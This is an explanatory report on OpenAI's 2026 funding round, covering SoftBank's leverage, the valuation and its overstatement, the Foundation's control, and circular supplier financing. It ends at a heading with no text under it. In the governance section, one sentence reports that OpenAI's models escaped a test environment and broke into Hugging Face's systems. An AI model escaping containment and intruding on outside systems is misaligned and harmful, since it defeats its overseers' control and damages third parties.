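SoftBank defends its borrowing mainly by pointing to its loan-to-value ratio, which is its adjusted net debt divided by the value of the shares it owns. The company aims to keep the ratio below 25% in normal times and below 35% even in an emergency, and it said in February that the OpenAI investment would not change those limits. In SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review*, the chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, pointed to a record net asset value (the value of its holdings minus net debt) of ¥40.1 trillion at the end of March and wrote that the year's progress had "reinforced my confidence in our strategy". When investors worried in August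 about an AI bubble, SoftBank replied that supply was "very much short", according to Benzinga's *SoftBank Shrugs Off AI Bubble Fears* (2026).

The ratio looks comfortable. 虎嗅 reported that net debt rose from ¥8.2 trillion to ¥10.8 trillion, and The Star put net asset value at ¥58.3 trillion in August. Those figures imply that net debt was roughly 16% of the value of SoftBank's holdings, though they may be from different days and SoftBank borrowed more in September. On this estimate, a 30% fall in the value of OpenAI would raise the ratio only to about 17%. To reach 25%, SoftBank's holdings as a whole would have to lose more than a third of their value.

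That is reassuring if only OpenAI loses value, but less so if AI shares fall generally. 虎嗅 observed that the ratio had improved only because Arm's share price had risen, while the debt had grown. Arm's price and OpenAI's valuation both depend on demand for AI, so they could easily fall together. SoftBank has also arranged $20 billion of borrowing against its Arm shares, so both groups of lenders could make demands at once in a slump.

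The ratio also leaves out the cost of the debt. SoftBank's interest expenses roughly doubled from a year earlier to ¥265.8 billion (about $1.7 billion) in the quarter to June, before it issued the September bonds at more than 9%.

### The results of November 2026

On November 10, SoftBank reported a net loss of ¥1.115 trillion ($7.02 billion) for July to September, its first quarterly loss in nearly two years. Analysts had expected a small profit, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). One cause was a $3.7 billion charge for power equipment that SoftBank had ordered for American data centers. Goto said the company had rushed to secure equipment that was in short supply.

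SoftBank's profits had come to depend heavily on OpenAI's valuation. In the same quarter of 2025, the company had earned ¥2.5 trillion, helped by a ¥2.2 trillion gain on OpenAI.

SoftBank's shares had lost about a third of their value over the year, including a drop of as much as 13% on September 14, after Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 (Kageyama, 2026, *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*). They rose nearly 14% on the day of the November results, before SoftBank published them, and fell as much as 11% the next morning.

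## What an $852 billion valuation measures

Investors in the March 2026 round bought about a seventh of OpenAI. The $852 billion valuation applies the price they paid per share to the other six-sevenths, even though OpenAI's shares are not all equally valuable.

### Before and after the new money

A pre-money valuation is what a company and its new investors agree the company is worth before their investment. The post-money valuation adds the cash they invest. If a company has 80 shares and sells 20 new ones at $1 each, its pre-money valuation is $80, its post-money valuation is $100, and the new investors own 20% of it.

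OpenAI's $852 billion post-money valuation is its pre-money valuation of $730 billion plus the $122 billion raised in the round. In February, when only Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had signed up, the new money came to $110 billion, so reports at the time gave a post-money valuation of $840 billion. Some reports confused the pre-money and post-money valuations. *OpenAI Secures $110 Billion Funding with Major Tech Partnerships* (Miller, 2026) said the funding had boosted OpenAI's valuation to $730 billion, which was its value without the funding.

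The valuation rose from $840 billion to $852 billion because OpenAI was raising another $12 billion by selling more shares at the same price, so the increase did not make anyone's shares more valuable. A company can report a higher post-money valuation by raising more money on the same terms.

Excluding the $122 billion raised in the round, OpenAI was valued at $730 billion, 46% more than the $500 billion of the October 2025 employee sale. This is the fair comparison because the employee sale raised no new money. The $852 billion valuation, which includes the new money, is 70% above $500 billion.

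### The price of one share

OpenAI did not announce a share price, but dividing the cost of Amazon's second block by the number of shares in it gives a precise figure:

$34,999,999,447.98 ÷ 50,895,254 = $687.69 (more exactly, $687.6869)

Dividing the valuations by the share price gives the number of shares they imply:

| | Valuation | Implied number of shares |
|---|---|---|
| Before the round | $730 billion | about 1.06 billion |
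| Sold in the round | $122 billion | about 177 million |
| After the round | $852 billion | about 1.24 billion |

These share counts are inferred, as OpenAI has not published them. They assume that every investor paid Amazon's price and that OpenAI calculated its valuation on the usual "fully diluted" basis. A fully diluted count treats all preferred shares as if converted into common stock and includes employees' stock options, even some set aside but not yet granted. Shareholders therefore probably held fewer than 1.24 billion shares.

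### Why nobody could sell the whole company for that price

Buying all of OpenAI would be a different deal from investing in the funding round. A buyer might pay extra for control, or might be unable to finance the purchase. The nonprofit would also have to approve the sale in writing beforehand, under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025).

The valuation also applies the price of the newest preferred shares to every share in the company. The same memorandum mentions two classes of common stock, Class N for the nonprofit and Class B, and Amazon's letter mentions two kinds of Series C preferred stock. An investor who pays $687.69 for a Series C share gets part ownership of the company and some protection if it does badly, so a share without that protection should be worth less.

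One of these protections applies if the company later sells shares at a lower price. Preferred stock has a conversion price, which determines how many common shares each preferred share converts into. If a Series C share has a conversion price of $687.69, it converts into one common share. Suppose OpenAI later sold stock at $500. Under the most generous protection, a "full ratchet", the conversion price would also fall to $500, and each Series C share would convert into about 1.38 common shares. More common formulas give a smaller adjustment that depends on how much stock the company sells at the lower price. Amazon's letter refers to such adjustments, but the formula is in a separate certificate. Under any of these formulas, the extra shares reduce the ownership stakes of shareholders without the protection, such as employees with common stock.

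### Research on how much such valuations overstate

The best-known study of this problem is *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2017), by the finance professors Gornall and Strebulaev. They examined 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Lawyers and law students helped them extract the terms of each class of shares from the companies' certificates of incorporation, which set out shareholders' rights.

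Gornall and Strebulaev assumed that the latest investors had paid a fair price for their shares, including the protections attached to them. They considered the range of values at which the company might be sold, listed or closed, and when that might happen, and worked out what each class of shares would receive in each case. From this they calculated what the whole company had to be worth to justify the latest investors' price. They assumed that a company's value swings by about 90% a year, and that investors wait four years on average before it is listed, sold or closed.

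Their standard example is a company that raises $100 million at a post-money valuation of $1 billion, selling shares at $1 each. Because of the preferred shareholders' liquidation preference, a common share is worth only about 78 cents, and the company as a whole is worth $771 million. The valuation therefore overstates its value by 30%. Changing one feature of the deal can change the result considerably:

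| Change to the standard example | Overstatement |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| No unissued employee options in the share count | 23% |
| New investors are repaid before earlier ones | 36% |
| New investors get at least their money back in an IPO | 56% |
| New investors get twice their money back in a sale | 94% |
| New investors put in $400 million instead of $100 million | 14% |

Post-money valuations of the 135 companies averaged 50% above fair value, with a median of 37%. The published version, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), revised the average to 48%, so a typical $1 billion valuation corresponded to a fair value of about $680 million. Common shares were more overvalued, by 56%, according to Gornall and Strebulaev (2019).

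The payments company Square was an extreme case. In October 2014 it sold preferred shares at $15.46, which implied a valuation of $6 billion, but it guaranteed the buyers at least $18.56 worth of stock per share in an IPO. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that Square was worth $2.2 billion. When it went public a year later at $9 a share, its value before the IPO proceeds was $2.66 billion, and the guarantee gave those investors an extra $93 million of stock.

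Gornall and Strebulaev tested how much their result depends on three of the model's assumptions, changing one at a time. The median overstatement fell only from 37% to 34% when they cut volatility to 50%, to reflect that large companies may be less volatile than the model assumes. It fell to 28% when preferred shareholders lost their protections a quarter of the time, as might happen in a later rescue, and to 27% when they never blocked an IPO that hurt them. The size of the overstatement is therefore fairly uncertain, but the median valuation was still too high in every test.

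A more basic limitation is that the method assumes the latest investors paid the correct price, so it cannot detect a bubble. It also does not adjust for investors such as Amazon and Nvidia, which may accept a higher price because they expect to sell to OpenAI.

OpenAI's overstatement is probably well below the average. SoftBank Group disclosed that its preferred shares convert automatically into common stock on a listing, and it mentioned no minimum price or guaranteed return. Many of OpenAI's earlier investors also hold preferred stock, so the valuation overstates the value of fewer unprotected shares. Uber had similarly few special terms, and Gornall and Strebulaev put its overstatement at only 12%. At that rate, OpenAI would be worth about $761 billion, compared with $576 billion at the 48% average.

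That comparison could easily be wrong, because a single contract clause can matter a great deal. Gornall and Strebulaev calculated that Uber's valuation would have been overstated by 52% if its latest investors had been able to block a low-priced IPO.

### Counting money that investors had not yet paid

OpenAI included the round's full $122 billion in its $852 billion post-money valuation on March 31, although Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank still owed at least $66 billion. Without the unpaid money, the valuation would be at most about $786 billion.

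There is a reasonable case for including the cash that investors had not yet paid. They had not yet received the corresponding shares either, at least 96 million of them, so the price per share is $687.69 whether or not both are counted. But even if that price was exactly right, $852 billion overstated what OpenAI was worth that day, because it included cash the company did not yet have. Gornall and Strebulaev make a similar point about unissued employee options: planning to issue more shares does not make a company more valuable.

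The right to pay later at a fixed price also has value. SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to invest at a pre-money valuation of $260 billion, and paid its $22.5 billion instalment that December, after employees had sold shares at a $500 billion valuation. SoftBank's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) treats this right as a forward contract, an agreement to buy later at a set price, and includes a gain on it from before SoftBank paid. That gain came at the expense of OpenAI's other owners, who would have given up fewer shares for the same money at the later price.

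In the 2026 round, Amazon's right to choose when to buy was valuable in the same way, although a listing would have forced it to pay $687.69 per share even if the shares had fallen. The price Amazon paid for its first block therefore reflects rights and obligations as well as shares, so it is a slightly unreliable guide to what one share was worth.

The problem shrank as Amazon and SoftBank paid the rest of their money, but reports could still give different totals for the same investor. 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026) put SoftBank's investment at $64.6 billion in its headline but at $54.6 billion in its text. The lower figure was the total at the end of September, a day before the last instalment.

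### Other ways to put a value on OpenAI

The usual measure of a listed company's value is its market capitalization, the current share price multiplied by the number of shares. Investors set that price by trading every day, usually in shares with identical financial rights. OpenAI was not listed in spring 2026, so it had no market capitalization.

The closest thing to a public market price came from the secondary market, where existing shareholders sell to new buyers. On April 2, two days after the round closed, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Falling Out of Favor With Secondary Buyers* (2026) reported that some OpenAI shares had become almost impossible to sell as investors turned to its rival Anthropic. Smalera, writing for the resale marketplace Augment, cited Bloomberg figures showing $600 million of unsold OpenAI shares and bids that valued the company at about $765 billion, 10% less than in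 the round.

The venture investor Nichols (2026), in *OpenAI Pre-IPO Shares*, reported a more favorable resale price of about $714 a share, which he equated to a valuation of $881 billion. This is weaker evidence for the spring because he does not date the quote and gives the round's share price as about $694, which does not match the price in Amazon's contract.

The lower bids show that shareholders could not readily sell at $687.69. They do not show that the round's investors overpaid by 10%, because sellers in the secondary market often hold common stock or older preferred stock, which should trade at a discount to Series C. The unsold shares were also worth less than 0.1% of OpenAI.

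OpenAI later bought back shares from its own employees in a $7 billion offer at the same $852 billion valuation. Vested Finance's *OpenAI’s $7 billion tender reveals a bigger shift in private markets* pointed out that this did not confirm the valuation, because OpenAI was the buyer. In the 2025 employee sale, by contrast, the buyers were outside investors such as Thrive and Dragoneer, according to Fortune (2025), although SoftBank, which also bought shares, already had a large interest in OpenAI's valuation.

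According to Quartz (2026), SoftBank paid $34.6 billion for its OpenAI stake and recorded it in its accounts at a book value of $79.6 billion on March 31, 2026. For a stake of about 11%, that implies a value of roughly $730 billion for OpenAI. Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026) confirms that the OpenAI valuation SoftBank used rose from $260 billion to $730 billion within the year.

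Book value is therefore not an independent check on the round's price. The new price added $25 billion to the value of SoftBank's stake in one quarter, according to the Financial Times' *SoftBank profits surge on $25bn gain for OpenAI stake*. Gornall and Strebulaev found that most mutual funds likewise revalued all their shares in a company at the price of its latest round, even when the older shares had weaker rights.

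| Measure, spring 2026 | Value of OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Funding round, pre-money | $730 billion | SoftBank Group |
| Funding round, post-money | $852 billion | OpenAI |
| Market capitalization | None, because OpenAI was unlisted | |
| Bids in private resales | about $765 billion | Smalera |
| Resale price, undated | about $881 billion | Nichols |
| SoftBank's book value | about $730 billion | Calculated from Quartz |

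Stock market investors could already buy a small indirect interest in OpenAI through SuRo Capital (2026), a listed fund that held older OpenAI preferred shares through another fund. SuRo valued that holding at $59.3 million at the end of March, more than three times its cost. SuRo's own shares traded at $10.71 that day, 25% below their net asset value. The discount suggests skepticism about SuRo's private holdings, but OpenAI made up only 15% of the portfolio, and investors did not yet have the new asset value, which SuRo published in May.

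## Who owned and controlled OpenAI after the round

After the round, the OpenAI Foundation owned less than a quarter of OpenAI Group PBC, and Microsoft owned about as much, but only the Foundation could appoint the company's directors. In most companies, shareholders have votes roughly in proportion to their shares.

### Stakes before and after

OpenAI has not published a full list of its shareholders. It disclosed the Foundation's and Microsoft's stakes in October 2025, and SoftBank disclosed its own before and after the round. The other figures below are calculated from those stakes, the amounts investors committed and the two valuations.

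| Owner | Before the round | After the round |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% (disclosed) | 22% (calculated) |
| Microsoft | about 27% (disclosed) | about 23%, plus at most 1% bought in the round (calculated) |
| SoftBank | about 11% (disclosed) | about 13% (disclosed) |
| Amazon | None disclosed | 5.9% (calculated) |
| Nvidia | Small, not disclosed | 3.5%, plus its earlier shares (calculated) |
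| Employees and other earlier investors | about 36% (calculated) | about 31% (calculated) |
| Other buyers in the round, including Microsoft | | 1.4% (calculated) |

The calculations assume that nothing else changed the number of shares between October and March. They also count every share that investors had agreed to buy, although many were still unpaid on March 31. Nvidia and SoftBank were each due to pay $10 billion on July 1 and another $10 billion on October 1, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026). Including Amazon's $35 billion, about $75 billion of shares were still to be issued, so the Foundation still owned about 24% when the round closed.

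Existing owners' percentages fell because of dilution: the company issued new shares, and they did not buy enough of them to keep up. The Foundation's 26% came to about 276 million of the 1.06 billion shares implied by the round's price. The round added about 177 million shares, which brought the total to 1.239 billion:

276 million ÷ 1,239 million = 22.3%

The Foundation kept all its shares, and dilution alone did not reduce the value of its stake. The stake went from 26% of a company valued at $730 billion to 22.3% of one valued at $852 billion, so it was worth about $190 billion both before and after the round. Dilution costs existing owners money only if the company sells new shares for less than they are worth.

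The method gives SoftBank a stake of 12.9%, which matches the 13% it disclosed. Dilution would have cut its earlier 11% to 9.4%, and its $30 billion bought another 3.5%.

In April 2026, a supposedly leaked ownership table with quite different numbers spread online. Parameter reported that someone appeared to have compiled it from public filings and resale transactions. *Leaked Cap Table (2026)* lists the Foundation at 25.8%, worth $220 billion, and Microsoft at 26.79%. Those figures are hard to believe because others bought a seventh of the company, so each owner's percentage would have fallen noticeably unless it had also received many new shares. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of legal and AI safety advocates that has criticized the restructuring, valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, which fits the calculation above much better.

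A tax filing shows that the Foundation held $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares on December 31, 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The rights are probably the warrant the Foundation received in the October 2025 reorganization. OpenAI did not disclose the warrant's value at the time.

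A proposal by OpenAI could reduce the Foundation's stake further. The company suggested that several AI developers each give the US government 5% of their equity, but Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not explained where its own 5% would come from. If OpenAI issued new shares, every owner's percentage would shrink by a twentieth, and the Foundation's would fall to about 21%. If the Foundation supplied the shares, its stake would fall to about 17% and the other investors would keep their current percentages.

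Elon Musk sued OpenAI and Altman for $150 billion over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins, but a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The reorganization and the resulting ownership stakes stayed in place.

### How a minority owner stays in control

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N common stock. Under a memorandum with the California Department of Justice, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors as long as the Foundation holds this stock. The Foundation could still appoint every director if it owned only 5% of the company. Only the Foundation's board can give up the Class N stock.

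OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or issue more Class N shares. It needs the same approval to create new shares that vote on the election of directors, except for some Class B common stock. Without this restriction on new voting shares, the company could have sold investors enough votes to make the Class N stock powerless in those elections.

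Shareholders other than the Foundation can also remove directors, through a two-thirds shareholder vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which cites the company's certificate of incorporation. They can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months, and the Foundation appoints the replacements.

The round made a removal vote slightly easier to win. If every share carries one vote, which is not certain, the Foundation now needs allies with just over 11% of the shares to block a removal, up from about 7% before the round. SoftBank's stake alone would still be enough for the Foundation to block one.

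### Whether the new shares carry votes

Amazon's contract mentions two kinds of new stock, Series C and Series C-NV. Series C-NV is probably non-voting, because "NV" commonly stands for "non-voting" and companies often create a non-voting version of a share class for investors that can't hold votes or don't want them. But the contract never defines the abbreviation, and "NV" probably means Nevada in the name of the Amazon subsidiary that signed it, Amazon.com NV Investment Holdings, which is a Nevada company.

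Amazon agreed to buy ordinary Series C shares. Their rights are set out in a separate certificate, so the letter does not show what their holders can vote on. OpenAI Group could not have let those holders vote for directors without the Foundation's approval, and Not For Private Gain found no sign by September 2026 that the Foundation's powers had changed.

The letter also classes the Foundation as an "affiliate" of OpenAI, a term that covers companies and the parties that control them. It excludes Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank from that term with respect to their investments. This is consistent with the Foundation's legal control, but a definition the parties agreed on doesn't show how much influence a large investor has in practice.

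### What the directors must weigh

In ordinary business decisions, such as setting a subscription price or approving a data center contract, OpenAI Group's directors must balance profit against the mission and other people's interests, but they don't have to put the mission first. In safety decisions, they must consider only the mission, even if delaying a model would cost stockholders billions of dollars.

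The rule's effect therefore depends largely on what counts as a safety or security question, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. Not For Private Gain welcomed the rule but regretted that it did not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. The coalition considered the new arrangement a significant downgrade because the nonprofit had previously controlled the management of the whole business.

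The safety rule was one of about 20 conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware set in 2025. The table shows what was known about some of the others a year later.

| Condition | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release | The committee had formally requested two delays |
| The committee's chair serves only on the Foundation's board | Zico Kolter held the post |
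| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board within a year | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| Most OpenAI Group directors are independent | Altman was the only executive, but the board judges its own members' independence |
| OpenAI Group gives the Foundation staff and resources free of charge | The agreement was not public |
| OpenAI Group reports publicly on its mission every year | It had published no report by September |
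| The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or weaker Class N rights | No such change was known |

The attorneys general supervise nonprofits, so they act mainly through the Foundation. If its directors appointed people who ignored the mission, or failed to stop a dangerous release for commercial reasons, a state could sue them for breaching their duties. OpenAI Group's executives must also be available to meet California officials every quarter.

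### Does dependence on investors weaken the Foundation?

In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, the coalition argued that OpenAI's original structure was meant to harness market forces without letting them "overwhelm its charitable purpose". The worry is that the Foundation could keep every legal power and still stop using them. Put together from several critics' points, the argument runs as follows:

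1. OpenAI needs more money than its customers provide, so it has to keep returning to investors.
2. Investors can refuse to pay unless OpenAI changes its rules.
3. Most of the people who could resist on the Foundation's behalf also direct the business that needs the money.
4. The Foundation's wealth is almost entirely in OpenAI shares, so it loses too when their value falls.
5. The Foundation will therefore tend not to use its powers when that would cost investors a lot.

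OpenAI needs investors' money, and its removal of profit caps in 2025 to secure SoftBank's investment is good evidence that investors can change its rules. But investors still paid in full after the attorneys general insisted that the nonprofit keep control, which suggests that they cared much more about their returns than about who appointed the board.

The overlap between the boards is a more serious problem. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year. To overrule the company, they would have to vote as Foundation directors against a decision they had just made as company directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. *OpenAI Report Card* also criticized a $20 billion contract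 with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes.

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million, so nearly all of its wealth now depends on OpenAI's share price. Its warrant pays off only if that price rises more than tenfold. Not For Private Gain feared this incentive would encourage the Foundation to favor speed over caution.

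OpenAI replies that the nonprofit legally controls the company and that its shares help it pursue the mission. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would control the new corporation and become a significant shareholder. On this view, a more valuable company gives the Foundation more to spend on the public. OpenAI defends the shared directors as a way "to avoid fragmented governance".

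The best evidence for OpenAI's side comes from Kolter, who testified in the Musk trial that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no pushback. This suggests that the Foundation sometimes uses its powers. The evidence would be stronger if Kolter or OpenAI had disclosed which models were involved and how much the delays hurt the company, because OpenAI would have little reason to resist a delay that did it little harm.

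In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The coalition Not For Private Gain cited this serious failure and rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The incident is a good reason to doubt the company's safety oversight but weak evidence of investor pressure, since a company can run careless tests without investors asking it to.

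The argument is most convincing for ordinary business decisions, where directors may legally weigh stockholders' interests anyway. The incentives it describes are also real for safety decisions, but nobody has yet shown that the Foundation yielded to them.

### Sales to individuals through banks and ARK funds

The individuals who bought more than $3 billion of shares in the round together own about 0.35% of OpenAI. They were clients of three "very large banks", which Axios did not name, and bought in a private placement, a sale not open to the general public. US rules largely restrict such sales to people with high incomes or more than $1 million in assets besides their home.

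OpenAI did not publish the minimum investment, the banks' fees or the limits on resale. Under US securities law, buyers of privately placed shares in an unlisted company must usually wait at least a year to resell them freely, and the company's contracts may be stricter. Even then they need to find a buyer, which some OpenAI shareholders were struggling to do that spring.

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, defended the sale as part of the company's mission to benefit everyone, which she told Axios included "access to the economic upside" as well as to the technology. This defense is weak because the buyers were clients of three banks, and most of them were presumably wealthy already. They were also in a worse position than Amazon or Nvidia, which could hope to profit from supplying OpenAI even if the shares did badly.

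Friar's point applies better to the funds run by ARK Invest, the investment firm led by Cathie Wood. OpenAI announced on March 31 that several of ARK's exchange-traded funds (ETFs) would include OpenAI. ETF shares trade on a stock exchange, so anyone with a brokerage account, wealthy or not, can buy or sell them on any trading day. Investors pay the fund's annual fee.

However, ETF investors get only a small amount of OpenAI stock for their money. US rules bar an ETF from buying more hard-to-sell assets once these exceed 15% of the fund, so $1,000 invested in one would normally buy at most about $150 of OpenAI shares, and probably much less. The fund also has to estimate the daily value of its OpenAI shares, which have no daily market price. If its estimate is too high, people who buy into the fund may overpay, to the benefit of those who sell.

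## Investors that are also suppliers

Amazon and Nvidia committed $80 billion of the $122 billion, about two-thirds of the round, and both sell computing capacity that OpenAI needs. When a supplier invests in its own customer like this, critics call the deal circular financing and worry that the supplier is partly paying for its own sales.

### How circular financing differs from loans and discounts

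A supplier can help a customer afford its products in other ways. With a vendor loan, the supplier lends the customer the purchase price or lets it pay later, and the customer has to repay whether or not its business succeeds. Nvidia does this on a small scale by giving financially strong customers up to a year to pay for large orders. With a discount, the supplier charges less and reports less revenue. In a circular deal, the supplier reports the full price as revenue and holds shares in the customer instead of a debt, and those shares may rise in value or become worthless.

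Companies also often invest in businesses they work with, for access to technology or for profit. Such an investment is circular to the extent that the customer would not have placed the same order without it. Outsiders can rarely establish this, but the contract terms are some evidence. Nvidia's abandoned letter of intent came close to a clear example, because it tied each payment to the installation of more Nvidia systems. Amazon's unpaid commitment would have lapsed if its collaboration agreement with OpenAI had ended. Nvidia has not published the contract for its $30 billion share purchase, so outsiders cannot check whether it has a similar clause.

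### What the suppliers invested and what OpenAI agreed to buy

OpenAI already had a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, when Amazon invested. The companies expanded the contract by $100 billion over eight years on the day they announced the investment. According to Amazon, OpenAI also committed to use about 2 gigawatts of capacity running on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. AWS became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's product for businesses that run teams of AI agents.

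Amazon's Trainium chip helps explain why the company wanted the deal. Amazon designed it as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's chips and needs large customers to justify the cost of each new generation. GeekWire noted that OpenAI was only the second major AI developer to commit to Trainium, after Anthropic.

OpenAI's agreement with Nvidia was for capacity rather than a dollar amount, with 3 gigawatts for inference (running finished models to answer users) and 2 gigawatts for training new ones. Jensen Huang estimated in August 2025 that Nvidia earned about $35 billion from each gigawatt of data center capacity. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would bring Nvidia roughly $175 billion, although newer chips may cost more.

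Microsoft's deal was different because it did not come with a new investment. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. GeekWire described the commitment as made in exchange for rights Microsoft gave up that month. Microsoft had by then committed $13 billion to OpenAI over several years, according to its own accounts.

| Supplier | Investment | What OpenAI agreed to buy | Investment as a share of purchases |
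|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $138 billion of cloud services | 36% |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | 5 gigawatts of capacity, worth roughly $175 billion to Nvidia (estimated) | about 17% |
| Microsoft | $13 billion, plus an undisclosed amount in the 2026 round | $250 billion of cloud services | about 5% |

The three investments come to about a sixth of the purchases, so OpenAI has to find most of the money elsewhere. The Nvidia row partly overlaps with the others, because cloud companies buy Nvidia chips and rent them to OpenAI.

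But OpenAI receives the investments early and pays its suppliers over many years. If it spreads its $138 billion of spending with Amazon evenly over eight years, it will pay about $17 billion a year, so Amazon's $50 billion investment would cover almost the first three years. The money would last longer if the bills start small and grow, as they usually do when a supplier still has to build the data centers.

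### One dollar through the accounts

Suppose Amazon buys $1 of OpenAI shares, OpenAI spends that dollar on AWS, and the service costs Amazon 65 cents to provide. The 65-cent figure is an assumption, chosen to leave Amazon a healthy profit.

| Step | Amazon's accounts | OpenAI's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys shares | Cash falls by $1; investments rise by $1 | Cash and shareholders' equity rise by $1 |
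| OpenAI pays AWS | Cash and revenue rise by $1 | Cash falls by $1; costs rise by $1 |
| Amazon provides the service | Cash falls by 65 cents; costs rise by 65 cents | No change |
| Result | 35 cents of profit and $1 of shares | A $1 loss, unless its own customers cover the cost |

Amazon can count OpenAI's payment as revenue because it provided the service, but Amazon's investment is not revenue for OpenAI because it comes from an owner. Neither company has done anything improper. US accounting rules require a supplier to deduct from its revenue any amount it pays a customer beyond the value of what it gets in return. That rule is hard to enforce when the supplier gets unlisted shares, because nobody knows their fair price.

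After all three steps, Amazon has spent a net 65 cents and owns shares that it bought for $1. If OpenAI would not have placed the order without the investment, Amazon breaks even if the shares are worth 65 cents, while an investor that sells nothing to OpenAI needs them to be worth $1.

OpenAI often pays Nvidia indirectly, by paying a cloud company that buys Nvidia's chips. In its report for the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia estimated that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue in this way. Nvidia did not name the company, but OpenAI uses that phrase to describe itself in its press releases.

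A later rise in OpenAI's valuation can add a second kind of profit. Nvidia carries its stakes in private companies at cost and revalues them when similar shares sell at a new price. It reports the change under "other income", separately from its sales. In the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, which ended on July 26, 2026, Nvidia's gains on shares in all companies, listed and private, came to $23.7 billion, or 17% of its pre-tax profit. Net profit includes these gains but operating profit does not, so an investor who looks only at net profit could mistake rising share prices for growing chip sales.

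In November 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 14% in one day, partly on news that the SEC was examining its accounting. No report has said that the SEC was looking at circular deals. The news organizations that broke the story could not identify the accounting issues, but they drew attention to a change in how Nvidia reported sales by country, according to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026). The inquiry was at an early stage and could end without charges, according to *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

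### Nvidia's guarantees for a data center in Ohio

In August 2026 Nvidia took on a possible cost much larger than its share purchase. It promised to make some of the payments, up to $105 billion, if an OpenAI affiliate defaults on its lease of data centers in Pike County, Ohio. The affiliate plans to rent them from affiliates of SB Energy, an energy company that SoftBank backs.

A developer that builds for one tenant usually borrows against the rent the tenant has promised, so lenders want to know whether the tenant will still be paying in 20 years. OpenAI was losing money and did not have a credit rating strong enough to satisfy them. Nvidia said in its quarterly report that it believes AI developers have plenty of demand but lack the "investment-grade financing capacity" to secure the infrastructure they need. Nvidia therefore acts as a co-signer on the tenant's lease.

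The report describes how the guarantees work:

- They cover leases for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, in nine phases. The first should be ready in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028.
- Each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease starts, so Nvidia's exposure grows as SB Energy completes the buildings. It then shrinks over the 20-year lease as OpenAI pays.
- Nvidia covers defined portions of the rent and power payments, not the full cost of the site.
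- The guarantees end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.
- In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia may also choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts.

When the deal was signed, Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that Nvidia was backing the value of the data centers, not OpenAI's rent. Nvidia's report, published nine days later, does not support that distinction, because Nvidia must pay if the tenant defaults, and the amount depends on rent and power bills.

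Nvidia's $30 billion share purchase gave OpenAI cash that it could spend on anything, and Nvidia can lose no more than it paid. The guarantee gives OpenAI no cash. It helps OpenAI's landlord borrow, and it costs Nvidia nothing unless OpenAI defaults. It also gives Nvidia no share of OpenAI's future profits, so Nvidia's return has to come from the chips it sells for the site. The $105 billion guarantee is not part of the $122 billion round, and adding the two would count a promise to cover OpenAI's bills as money raised.

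In July, Nvidia was considering a larger deal, with a $250 billion guarantee for a 10-gigawatt campus plus $350 billion of financing for chips (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). By late August, it had cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). Nvidia mostly reduced the size of the project it was supporting. The amount per gigawatt barely changed, from $25 billion in the July plan to $24.7 billion in the signed deal.

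Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The maximum it could owe under guarantees for all its partners had risen to $118 billion, still including up to $105 billion for OpenAI's project. In November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the OpenAI guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). She may have been talking mainly about smaller cloud companies, but the condition fits the phased terms in Nvidia's report.

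### Does supplier money inflate demand?

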